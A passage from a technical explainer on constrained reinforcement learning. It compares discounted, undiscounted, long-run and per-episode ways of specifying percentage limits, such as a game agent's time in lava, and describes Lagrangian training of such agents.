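or about 0.5%. The agent meets the 1% limit comfortably. In fact it could enter the lava as early as step 44 and still meet it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of the same behaviour is about 54%, closer to the truth but still well short of 75%.

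The error can go the other way. An agent that starts its episode in lava and steps out at once has a plain share of 0.5%, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the first step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the discounted share is 10%. This is ten times the limit, even though the designer would hardly notice the behaviour.

Both errors are plausible in the arena. The start, goal, marker and lava ponds change position at random every episode, which should spread lava encounters over time to some extent. But energy falls at every step until the agent recharges. If the agent starts with a full battery, it can run out only late in the episode, when being out of energy adds little to a discounted share. Looking at the marker has the opposite problem. If the agent starts facing the wrong way and needs two steps to turn round, those steps take up 19% of the discounted time in a long episode,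 almost twice the allowance, but only 1% of the plain count in a 200-step episode.

In practice, Roy and colleagues do not use the discounted share to check the thresholds. They take a batch of $N$ recent steps and compute the plain average,

$$\tilde{J}_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} C(s_i, a_i),$$

which gives every step the same weight wherever it occurred in its episode. Training compares this average with the threshold when it adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. In the arena the batch contains the latest 2,000 steps, so a 1% limit allows 20 of them in lava. In OpenWorld, Roy and colleagues tightened the lava limit to 0.1% and used batches of 5,000 steps, which allows five. The agent that spends 75% of its time in lava would fail this check immediately.

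The algorithm still uses discounting in its critics, the neural networks that estimate how much cost or reward will follow from an action in a given state. Roy and colleagues train one critic for each cost and one for the reward, and they keep the discount factor below 1 for numerical stability. The agent learns from the cost critics which actions lead to lava. The multiplier therefore depends on the undiscounted share of time, while the policy adapts to estimates of discounted cost. If an action leads to lava 50 steps later, that lava counts for only 0.5% of its full weight in the critic's estimate. The multiplier may rise because the agent is in lava too often, yet the policy receives almost no signal that the earlier action was the cause.

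A discount factor of 0.9 probably does little harm for lava, since an agent can nearly always avoid it by changing its last few actions. Energy may be harder, but an agent can still recharge shortly before the battery runs out. The discount factor would do more harm for a requirement whose violations follow from much earlier decisions, such as not getting trapped in a flooded part of a map.

The derivation justifies a limit on the discounted share of time, but the algorithm limits the undiscounted share, using discounted estimates. This is better for a designer, because "1% of the time" normally doesn't give extra weight to the first ten steps. However, theorems about discounted CMDPs no longer apply directly to the algorithm.

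Mixtures of this kind are common in deep reinforcement learning. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that the theory requires a factor $\gamma^t$ in the policy update as well as in the critic, but that practitioners usually leave it out of the policy update. When the real objective is undiscounted, they interpret the critic's discounting as a compromise that accepts some bias in exchange for estimates that are less noisy and easier for a network to represent. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) derives explicit bounds on the difference between the discounted and undiscounted distributions. Both works support using a discount factor as close to 1 as stable training allows, though neither is about percentage requirements.

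### How long episodes dilute a violation

The agent can influence even the plain share's denominator, which is the length of the episode. Suppose the limit is 1%. An agent that spends two steps in lava and reaches the goal in 100 steps breaks the limit, because its share is 2%. If it wanders on dry ground for another 100 steps before reaching the goal, its share falls to 1% and it complies, although it spent just as long in lava.

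The derivation hides this because it treats $T$ as fixed, whereas an arena episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. When the length varies, a limit on the plain share is a limit on a ratio, the expected number of lava steps divided by the expected length of the episode. Multiplying through by the length turns it back into an ordinary constraint on a sum:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t C(s_t,a_t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of steps}\right]} \le 0.01 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(C(s_t,a_t) - 0.01\right)\right] \le 0.$$

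In this form, each step in lava counts as 0.99 and each step outside it counts as −0.01. Ninety-nine steps outside lava therefore offset one step in it, whatever the agent does during them.

The batch average pools steps from many episodes, so long episodes can also compensate for short ones. Suppose that in nine episodes an agent takes a 20-step route with one step in lava, and in four others it stands still on dry ground until time runs out after 200 steps. The pooled share is 9 lava steps out of 980, or 0.9%, which meets the limit even though the agent spent 5% of its steps in lava in every episode where it did its job. Computing the share for each episode and then averaging over the 13 episodes gives 3.5%, which violates the limit. Both results could be called "the average share of time in lava", so the designer should specify which calculation to use.

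Other parts of the arena's specification also discourage dilution. The reward is discounted, so an agent earns less by arriving late, and the requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes rules out frequent idling. The agent that failed at the main task without this requirement stayed motionless in most episodes, which met all five behavioural limits. A slow but successful agent could still dilute its violations if the reward for speed were weak.

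A designer who worries about loitering can limit the number of violating steps per episode instead of their share. If the limit is an undiscounted total of, say, two lava steps, loitering does not help the agent meet it. The better measure depends on the reason for the requirement. If each step in lava injures the character, a count is the natural measure, because steps outside the lava do not undo the injury. A share makes more sense for the marker, because a character that takes longer to cross the arena should also spend longer looking at the marker.

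### Tasks without an end

Some tasks have no episodes at all. A game character that patrols a castle, or a controller that runs a network, continues indefinitely, and there is no episode length to divide by. The natural measure is the long-run average share,

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} C(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) compare this definition with the discounted one in *ACPO*. They assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so the long-run share does not depend on where it starts. For any given policy, the discounted share then approaches the long-run share as the discount factor approaches 1. They warn that limits on discounted cost favour policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term.

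In environments with traps, the discounted and long-run shares of time can differ almost completely. For example, an agent might walk down a corridor of 44 dry tiles into a basin of lava with no way out. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted share of lava is just under 1%, but its long-run share is 100%. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases the discounted share to 64%, but with a corridor of 459 tiles it would again be just under 1%. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the long-run average.

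The long-run share ignores any finite number of violations, so an agent could spend its first thousand steps in lava and still have a long-run share of 0%. Discounting has the opposite problem, because it gives early steps too much weight.

If the arena's episodes run one after another, they can also be treated as a single endless task. The long-run share of time in lava is then the expected number of lava steps per episode divided by the expected episode length. Roy and colleagues' batch average estimates this ratio, so in effect they impose a long-run limit on an agent whose reward is discounted.

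A separate line of research, in automated planning, starts from long-run shares of time. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, study how to compute a policy when the specification limits the proportion of time the agent spends in each state. They list several names for the problem, including steady-state control and steady-state policy synthesis. They also list applications, such as aircraft maintenance plans that must keep the long-run failure rate of components below a small threshold.

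Planning differs from learning in that the transition probabilities are known. In the simplest case, the planner can then treat the long-run frequencies themselves as the unknowns. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of time in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The planner solves

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise} \quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s', \\ & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \quad x(s,a) \ge 0, \\ & \sum_{s \in \text{lava}} \sum_a x(s,a) \le 0.01. \end{aligned}$$

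The first constraint requires the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The second makes the shares add up to 1, and the last uses the designer's percentage without conversion. The whole problem is linear, so standard software solves it quickly for environments of moderate size. Dividing each action's share by the total share of its state gives the policy. For example, if the agent spends 10% of its time in a state, made up of 4% on one action and 6% on another, it should choose the first action there with probability 0.4.

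Environments with several regions that the agent cannot leave make this harder. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of falling into the lava basin and staying there for ever, and otherwise never enters it. Its expected long-run share of time in lava is 1%, but the long-run share in any single run is either 0% or 100%. In such environments, a solution to a simple linear program also may not correspond to a policy that produces the intended frequencies. Atia and colleagues restrict the search to policies that preserve certain features of these closed regions, and they prove that their linear programs then yield policies that meet the specification. They also allow limits on the expected number of visits to states that the agent only passes through, which covers the early violations that a long-run share ignores.

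*Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) extends the specifications by combining limits on long-run shares with rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the battery is low, the agent eventually recharges". Its method looks for deterministic policies, which requires solving an integer linear program, and this is generally much slower than solving a linear one. *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (2025) considers several agents that must together visit places at given frequencies, like technicians who share an inspection schedule. With one agent and lower and upper bounds on each frequency, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the problem is harder with several agents.

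These planning methods need a complete model of the environment with a finite list of states, and the arena has neither. Learning under long-run limits is also less developed than learning under discounted ones. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes the constrained long-run problem as still poorly understood. Yu and colleagues present what they believe is the first computationally efficient algorithm whose total excess cost grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps $T$, in a broad class of environments with finitely many states. The excess share of time then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as much experience reduces the guaranteed excess to about a tenth. Still, the number of arithmetic operations grows with $T^{5/2}$ and with the square of the number of states. For a million steps,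 that means at least $10^{15}$ operations before multiplying by the factor for the states.

ACPO is the more practical option for a neural-network policy. It estimates long-run average costs directly and limits how much each update can change the policy. In Agnihotri and colleagues' own experiments on simulated robots, it outperformed methods designed for discounted costs, even when those used a large discount factor. Its guarantees depend on the agent always being able to reach any state from any other, so they would not cover the corridor that ends in a lava basin.

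## Share of time versus share of episodes

An agent that stays out of lava 99% of the time may still touch it in every episode. In 200-step episodes, a 1% limit allows an average of two lava steps per episode. An agent meets this limit exactly if it spends two steps in lava in every episode, or if it spends one episode in a hundred entirely in lava and never touches it in the other 99. The same 1% of steps can therefore affect anywhere from 1% to 100% of episodes.

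If the agent had a 1% chance of being in lava at each step, independently of all other steps, the chance of a clean episode would be $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Real violations tend to cluster, since an agent that has walked into a pond needs several steps to get out. For episodes of equal length, the exact relation is

$$\text{share of steps in lava} = \text{share of episodes that touch lava} \times \text{average share of time in lava in those episodes}.$$

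If each affected episode contains ten lava steps, the last factor is 5%, so a 1% share of steps corresponds to 20% of episodes.

Whether to limit the share of time or the share of episodes depends on the harm. If one touch of lava kills the character, the designer should limit the share of episodes that contain a touch. That kind of limit would be far too strict for the marker, because the character would have to keep it in view at every step of nearly every episode.

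### Safety over a whole episode

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, define a policy as $(1-\delta)$-safe if the agent stays within a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\Pr\left(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } t = 0, \dots, T\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

In the arena, the safe set is all the ground outside the lava, and $\delta = 0.01$ means that at least 99% of episodes never touch lava. This is a chance constraint, which requires a condition on the whole episode to hold with at least a stated probability. It is much stronger than requiring 99% safety at each step. The agent with independent violations is 99% safe at every step, but 87% of its episodes touch lava.

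In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) adopt this definition because an ordinary CMDP can allow violations in every episode as long as the average total stays below the limit. They consider that unsuitable for a self-driving car, where even one collision is unacceptable.

Standard CMDP algorithms cannot use the definition directly because they work with costs that add up step by step. Paternain and colleagues therefore replace it with a stricter limit on the share of unsafe steps.

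### How strict the step limit has to be

Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. An episode has $T+1$ steps, so

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Pr(s_t \notin S_{\text{safe}}) = \mathbb{E}[N] = (T+1) \times \text{share of unsafe steps}.$$

If the share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta/(T+1)$, the right-hand side is at most $\delta$ and the policy is $(1-\delta)$-safe. For $\delta = 1\%$ and 200 steps, the limit is 0.005%, or one lava step in 20,000. This is 200 times stricter than a 1% limit on steps. The result holds regardless of how violations depend on each other.

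Longer episodes need a lower share of unsafe steps, but the permitted number per episode is always $\delta$. A designer whose software limits undiscounted totals can enter 0.01 for any episode length, even if episodes end early when the agent reaches the goal.

Such a low limit is hard to measure during training. The batches of 2,000 steps that Roy and colleagues used in the arena would contain about ten full-length episodes. A single lava step in such a batch gives a share of 0.05%, so the measured share would always be either zero or at least ten times the limit.

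The union bound also covers several requirements at once. Paternain and colleagues trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among five obstacles, with a separate requirement to avoid each obstacle in at least 99.9% of episodes. An agent that meets all five requirements avoids every obstacle in at least 99.5% of episodes. The average safety for each obstacle reached its target after about 10,000 training iterations, but they evaluated the agent on only 500 episodes, which is few for checking such a high figure.

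Chen and colleagues prove a converse result, that 99% clean episodes guarantee at least 99% safe steps. Every step of a clean episode is safe, so even if the other episodes have no safe steps, the share of safe steps averaged over all episodes is at least the share of clean episodes. A requirement of 99% clean episodes is therefore at least as strict as the 1% step limit and no stricter than the 0.005% step limit.

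This proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, but episode lengths vary in the arena. Suppose 99 clean episodes last 20 steps each and one episode lasts 200 steps, all of them in lava. Then 99% of episodes are clean, but 200 of the 2,180 steps, or about 9%, are in lava. The guarantee still holds if the share is calculated within each episode and then averaged over episodes.

### Discounting weakens the guarantee

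The rule counts all steps equally, but most algorithms discount later costs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows what remains of the guarantee if the limit of $\delta/(T+1)$ applies to the discounted share of unsafe steps instead.

The last step of the episode has the smallest weight, $\gamma^T$. Dividing the discounted total of violations by this weight therefore gives a number at least as large as the undiscounted total. Combined with the union bound, this yields

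$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^T}.$$

Without discounting, $\kappa$ is 1 and the original rule applies. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 200 steps, $\kappa$ is about 3.2, so the guarantee weakens from 1% of episodes to 3.2%. An agent that violates the requirement in 3.2% of episodes, and only on the last step, would meet the discounted limit exactly, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

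Dividing the limit by $\kappa$ restores the original guarantee. For a target of 1% and 200 steps, the numbers are as follows:

| Discount factor | Guaranteed maximum share of affected episodes | Discounted share of steps that restores 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 0.999 | 1.1% | 0.0045% |
| 0.99 | 3.2% | 0.0016% |
| 0.95 | no guarantee | 0.000002% |

With the arena's discount factor of 0.9, $\kappa$ is about 64 million. Episode length matters just as much. At a discount factor of 0.99, lengthening episodes from 200 to 1,000 steps raises $\kappa$ from 3.2 to about 2,300, which pushes the bound above 100%. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety their agents achieved. They used discounting anyway because it worked better in practice.

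Their formula applies to episodes of fixed length. For tasks without an end, Paternain and colleagues prove a similar result over a limited period. If the discounted share of unsafe steps is at most $\gamma^{T_0}(1-\gamma)\delta$, the agent remains safe up to step $T_0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A time limit is usually necessary because an agent with even a small fixed chance of violation at each step will eventually violate the requirement if it runs for ever.

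### What the stricter limit costs

The rule of $\delta/(T+1)$ is no stricter than necessary if every affected episode contains exactly one unsafe step. This happens, for instance, when the first violation ends the episode, as in *Recovery RL*. But if each visit to lava lasts five steps, a step limit of 0.005% restricts visits to 0.2% of episodes, although the designer allowed 1%. The designer could relax the limit to 0.025%, but an agent might then learn to make shorter visits in more episodes.

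An unnecessarily strict limit may even leave no feasible policy. Suppose random gusts blow the character into a lava pond in 0.5% of episodes, whatever it does, and it needs five steps to climb out. It can still avoid the lava in 99.5% of episodes, but its expected number of lava steps per episode is 0.025, above the permitted 0.01.

Chen and colleagues derived a bound on how much reward the stricter limit can cost. Let $P^*$ be the best expected return with at least $1-\delta$ clean episodes, and $\hat{P}$ the best return under the step limit of $\delta/(T+1)$. Then

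$$\hat{P} \le P^* \le \hat{P} + \hat{\lambda}\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}.$$

Here $\hat{\lambda}$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the stricter problem. It measures how quickly the best return would rise if the designer loosened the step limit slightly. The proof compares the strict limit of $\delta/(T+1)$ with a loose limit of $\delta$. By the converse result, the loose limit permits every policy with enough clean episodes, so its best return is at least $P^*$. The loose limit adds $\delta T/(T+1)$ to the permitted share. The best return rises no faster as the limit loosens further, so the total gain is at most $\hat{\lambda}\,\delta T/(T+1)$. The result assumes that the agent's policy class can represent any policy.

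The bound can greatly overstate the loss. Suppose a short cut crosses five lava steps and adds 1 to the return, and the agent can take it at most once per 200-step episode. If 99% of episodes must be clean, the agent can take the short cut in the other 1%, which adds 0.01 to the average return. Under the strict step limit, it can do so in only 0.2% of episodes, which adds 0.002, so the true loss is 0.008. Five steps are 2.5% of an episode, so the multiplier is 1/0.025 = 40 and the bound is 40 × 0.01 × 0.995, or about 0.4. This is about 50 times the true loss because the loose limit would let the agent take the short cut in 40% of episodes.

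In a simulated navigation task, Chen and colleagues also found that the bound could be conservative. It became tighter at higher safety levels with a flexible class of policies, but did not clearly tighten in a second task with a less suitable class.

### Optimising the share of clean episodes directly

An algorithm can avoid the stricter limit by increasing the probability of a clean episode itself. Chen and colleagues do this with a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases some expected quantity. Let $G$ be the product of the safety indicators over the episode,

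$$G = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}}).$$

The product is 1 if every step is safe and 0 if even one is not. For an episode that starts in a safe state, the gradient of the probability of staying safe is

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{clean episode}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. After an episode in which the agent avoided lava, the algorithm makes all the actions taken in it more likely. If the agent touched lava, the safety term makes no change.

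The signal is therefore sparse for an untrained agent. If the agent has an independent 5% chance of being in lava at each step, only about one 200-step episode in 28,000 is clean and produces an update. The signal also doesn't identify the action that led the agent into lava, because every action in an episode receives the same weight.

A similar difficulty arises near the end of training, when nearly every episode is clean. An algorithm that reinforces the agent's behaviour in every clean episode learns little from each one. It needs the contrast with episodes that went wrong, which are only one in a hundred at the 99% target.

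Chen and colleagues' improved version estimates future safety instead of waiting for the episode to end. It replaces $G$ at step $t$ with the estimated probability of remaining safe from then on, or with 0 if the agent has been unsafe at any point up to that step. An agent that walks safely for 150 steps and then enters lava now gets a useful signal for those 150 steps, and actions that raised the estimated risk receive less weight. Chen and colleagues prove that the sum of these weights has lower variance than the original sum, but they note that the proof does not cover the full gradient estimate, which also includes the action terms.

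The estimate can be simple. In the navigation task with five obstacles, Chen and colleagues used a curve that rises from 0 to 1 with the agent's distance from the nearest obstacle, and learned only its position and steepness. A task with less obvious sources of danger would need a more complex model.

An ordinary CMDP can also express the episode requirement exactly if the state includes one extra bit recording whether the agent has already touched lava. The cost is then 1 on the first lava step of an episode and 0 on all later ones, so its expected undiscounted total equals the share of episodes that touch lava. The designer can set the limit to 0.01 without the union bound. Discounting would again give too little weight to late violations.

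Under any exact version of the episode requirement, an agent that has touched lava has no reason to leave it, because the episode already counts as a failure. A limit on the share of steps still penalises every further step in lava.

### Experiments with episode-level safety

Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Lunar Lander task. They required the spacecraft's speed to stay below 0.9 throughout the landing in 95% of episodes. They trained ten agents with each method and tested each agent on 200 episodes.

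Without any constraint, the lander kept to the speed limit for the whole episode in 84.3% of tests. A conventional constraint on the step average raised this to 89.0%. The gradient based on the product of indicators reached 93.3% with a similar return. The version that uses estimated future safety reached 95.3%, with a return close to that of the unconstrained lander.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the episode-level formulation. Chen and colleagues say that all the constrained methods used a level of 95%, which could mean either a 5% limit on unsafe steps or the strict limit of 5% divided by the number of steps. An agent that met the strict limit would have at least 95% clean episodes. The conventional agents averaged 89.0%, so either they had the looser limit or training failed to meet the strict one.

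They also tested two navigation tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym, in which a simple robot or a car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards:

| Task | Method | Return | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | No constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59% |
| Robot | Constraint on the step average | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39% |
| Robot | Constraint on the episode | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30% |
| Car | No constraint | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88% |
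| Car | Constraint on the step average | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38% |
| Car | Constraint on the episode | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06% |

The episode constraint gave higher average safety and return than the step constraint in both tasks. For the robot, the difference in return was small compared with the spread. The methods also used different underlying learning algorithms, which could account for part of the improvement.

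The safety column may not show the share of clean episodes. Chen and colleagues tested ten agents five times each. If each test was a single episode, that share would be a multiple of 2%, but the column includes figures such as 80.59%. Either each test covered several episodes or the column measures something else, such as the share of safe steps.

Mestres and colleagues had less success imposing the episode-level constraint directly. They found that it "tends to stall learning", possibly because its signal is sparse, so they trained their humanoid robot and drone with a discounted step cost based on $\delta/(T+1)$ instead. They also modified the cost near the edge of the safe set to encourage the robots to stay further inside it.

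The difference between tasks may explain the conflicting results. The lander already kept to its speed limit in 84% of episodes without any constraint, so most episodes could contribute to the gradient. An untrained humanoid is likely to fall over in nearly every episode, which leaves almost no episodes that satisfy the constraint. It might help to train first with a step cost and switch to the episode constraint once such episodes are common, though neither group reports trying this.

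### Requirements with two numbers

A designer may accept occasional short visits to lava but want to avoid episodes with many of them. The requirement could then be "in 95% of episodes, at most 1% of steps in lava". It has two percentages, one for the share of steps within an episode and one for the share of episodes that must comply. In a 200-step episode, 1% of steps is a budget of two lava steps, so the requirement is

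$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t=0}^{199} C(s_t,a_t) \le 2\right) \ge 0.95,$$

where $C$ is the indicator cost for lava. With a budget of zero instead of two, this becomes the requirement for clean episodes.

A limit on the average is again sufficient. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a positive value $b$ with probability at most its mean divided by $b$. If the mean number of lava steps is at most 0.1 per 200-step episode, a share of 0.05%, the chance of more than two is at most 0.1/2 = 5%. Since more than two steps means at least three, the designer could relax the limit on the mean to 0.15 steps, or 0.075%.

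The 0.05% limit from Markov's inequality may be much stricter than necessary. An agent that spends exactly two steps in lava every episode never exceeds its budget, but its average share is 1%, twenty times that limit.

The two-number requirement does not limit how bad the remaining episodes are. The agent may spend two steps in lava in 95% of episodes and every step in the other 5%, which gives an average share of almost 6%. A designer could prevent this by adding a limit on the overall share of steps in lava.

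In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) measured how much performance is lost under the average limit in a simulated electricity network with a storage battery. The agent chose when to charge and discharge the battery. The requirement was that the discounted total severity of transmission-line overloads exceed a budget of 0.3 in at most 15% of episodes. By Markov's inequality, keeping the mean of this total to at most 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 is enough to meet the requirement.

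This limit excluded some policies that met the actual requirement, including the best one. The best deterministic policy under the chance constraint had a return of 4.464. Under the average limit, the best policy could choose at random between several policies at the start of each episode, and its return was 4.455. The loss was only about 0.2%, but this was one small problem. In the arena, the limit would rule out a useful two-step short cut in nearly every episode, even if the designer wanted to permit it in all of them.

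### Why the agent may need to remember its budget

A policy for a two-number requirement may need to take into account how much of the budget the agent has used. Suppose the budget is two steps in lava per episode, and the agent reaches a lava pond that takes two steps to cross. It can cross if it has not yet touched lava, but should walk around if it has already spent two steps in lava. If it has spent three, it has already exceeded the budget and can cross without further penalty. A policy based only on the agent's position has to treat all three cases alike.

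Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) address this in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* by adding a running total of past costs to the state. With discounting, they rescale this total at every step to keep it comparable with future costs. The agents in the arena already observe similar information.

Lu and Yi use the remaining budget to calculate the probability of exceeding it. Let $q(s,b,h)$ be this probability when the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ with a budget of $b$ left. If the policy chooses action $a$ there, then, for an undiscounted count of lava steps,

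$$q(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q\big(s',\, b-C(s,a),\, h+1\big).$$

At the end of the episode, $q$ is 1 if the remaining budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Earlier values are calculated backwards from there. For example, suppose an agent taking a shortcut always steps on lava once, has a 10% chance of stepping on it a second time, and encounters no lava afterwards. The probability of exceeding the budget is then 0 with two steps left in the budget, 10% with one left and 100% with none left.

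The learner does not know the transition probabilities, so Lu and Yi's method estimates them from samples. At each step of the calculation, it uses the least favourable probabilities that are plausible given the data. If costs are not whole numbers, it rounds the starting budget down and each cost up. If the resulting estimate meets the limit, then with high confidence the policy meets the real requirement. The method can reuse the same samples to check any number of candidate policies.

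They prove that the number of samples needed has two main parts, one for estimating the reward accurately and one for confirming that the policy meets the chance constraint. The second part grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is a safety margin in the permitted violation probability, so halving the margin roughly quadruples it. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in general. In the battery experiment, 5,000 samples per state-action pair were enough to find the best policy in all 60 trials.

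The result concerns the amount of data needed, not computing time. Lu and Yi assume that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem but do not claim it can do so quickly. They also assume finitely many states and actions, with only a few possible next states for each. Their second method learns from episodes without estimating the transition probabilities, but it guarantees only an approximate local solution. It checks the final policy on fresh episodes and reports the case as unresolved if the policy fails.

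Moghimi and Ávila Pires developed an algorithm for neural networks that can limit the expected excess over the budget instead of the probability of exceeding it. For a two-step budget, an episode with five lava steps has an excess of three, and an episode with one or two has none. If steps are counted in whole numbers without discounting, every episode over budget has an excess of at least one, so limiting the expected excess to 0.05 also guarantees that at most 5% of episodes exceed the budget. The agent that always spends exactly two steps in lava has no excess, so this limit permits it, while the limit derived from Markov's inequality does not.

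On a simulated driving task, they compared this constraint with an ordinary limit on the mean. The agent with the ordinary limit had an average cost slightly below the budget but often exceeded it, sometimes by more than a factor of two. The agent with the excess constraint had an expected excess close to zero and lost relatively little return. Their policy also takes the budget as an input, so a designer can change it within the trained range without retraining.

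The two-number requirement can also be written as a quantile constraint. If at least 95% of episodes have no more than two lava steps, the 95th percentile of lava steps per episode is at most two. To train with such a constraint, an algorithm has to estimate the distribution of total costs, not just the mean. Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite Jung and colleagues (2022) for this approach, as well as methods that constrain conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst x% of episodes. A limit on the average over the worst 5% would restrict the number of lava steps in the episodes that the 95% requirement does not cover.

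Probabilistic temporal logic can express many of these requirements unambiguously. $\mathrm{G}$ means "always", $\mathrm{F}$ means "eventually" and $\mathrm{P}_{\ge p}$ sets a minimum probability. The formula $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\mathrm{G}^{\le 199}\, \neg\text{lava}]$ requires the agent to stay out of lava from step 0 to step 199 in at least 99% of episodes, and $\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\mathrm{F}\,\text{goal}]$ sets the same minimum for reaching the goal. The logic can also express conditions on order, such as staying out of lava until the agent has picked up protective boots. Extensions that track running totals can require the agent to reach the goal with at most two lava steps in 95% of episodes, and some versions have a separate operator for long-run shares of time. A model checker can calculate whether a given policy satisfies such a formula, but it normally needs a complete model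 of the environment. For a learned policy in a game engine, the formula still defines what "99%" means, but the designer needs test episodes to check whether the agent complies.

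## Training an agent to meet several thresholds at once

Once a designer has chosen the thresholds, training has to find a policy that meets all of them and still does the task well. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so they cannot directly handle a reward and several limits. The Lagrangian method combines the reward and the costs into one number and adjusts the weight of each cost during training.

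### The Lagrangian method

The method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K \ge 0} \; \left[ J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \left( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \right) \right],$$

where each $\lambda_k$ is the Lagrange multiplier for one constraint. If a policy breaks the lava limit, the bracket for lava is positive, and a larger multiplier makes the whole expression smaller without bound. If the policy meets every limit, the smallest value of the expression comes from setting all the multipliers to zero, which leaves the expected reward. The maximum over policies is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward, as in the original problem.

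In practice, training alternates between two steps. It first holds the multipliers fixed and improves the policy on the combined reward

$$R_\lambda(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda_1 C_1(s,a) - \dots - \lambda_K C_K(s,a),$$

which any standard algorithm can do. It then measures how often each behaviour occurs and changes each multiplier in proportion to the gap between the measured share $\tilde{J}_{C_k}$ and the threshold $\tilde{d}_k$:

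$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \lambda_k + \eta \left( \tilde{J}_{C_k} - \tilde{d}_k \right) \right).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the change. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, points out that a learning rate of zero results in a fixed penalty.

Suppose an agent may spend at most 1% of its steps in lava, the learning rate is 5 and the multiplier starts at 0.10, so the agent loses 0.10 for each step in lava. If it spends 4% of its steps there, the multiplier rises to 0.10 + 5 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.25. After training with this larger penalty, the agent spends 2% of its steps in lava, which is still above the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.25 + 5 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.30. If the share of steps in lava then drops to 0.5%, the multiplier falls to 0.30 + 5 × (0.005 − 0.01) = 0.275. The multiplier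 stops changing only when the share is exactly 1%, or when the multiplier is zero and the share is below 1%.

A strict limit makes the multiplier rise much faster than it falls. With the same learning rate, a batch of experience with 30% of its steps in lava raises the multiplier by 1.45, while a batch with no steps in lava lowers it by 0.05. It would therefore take 29 lava-free batches to reverse that increase. With a limit of 0.1%, it would take 299.

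### How Roy and colleagues train the agent

Roy and colleagues build their method on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that stores past experience and reuses it many times. It also gives the agent a small reward for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. In the arena, the algorithm stores up to a million steps and updates the policy after every 200 new ones, using 256 stored steps chosen at random.

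Separate critics estimate the reward and the costs, and the policy update weights their estimates by the current multipliers. These critics only have to adjust to changes in the agent's behaviour, while a single critic for the combined reward would also have to relearn its estimates whenever a multiplier changed.

Roy and colleagues update the multipliers every 2,000 steps, using only the latest 2,000, because older steps show how often an earlier policy entered lava. The policy changes about ten times in that period, so the measured share is an average over several slightly different policies. Freezing the policy while collecting the batch would avoid this but slow down learning. In preliminary experiments, updating the multipliers very often on a large batch made them overshoot, since the batch still contained violations from policies that training had already corrected.

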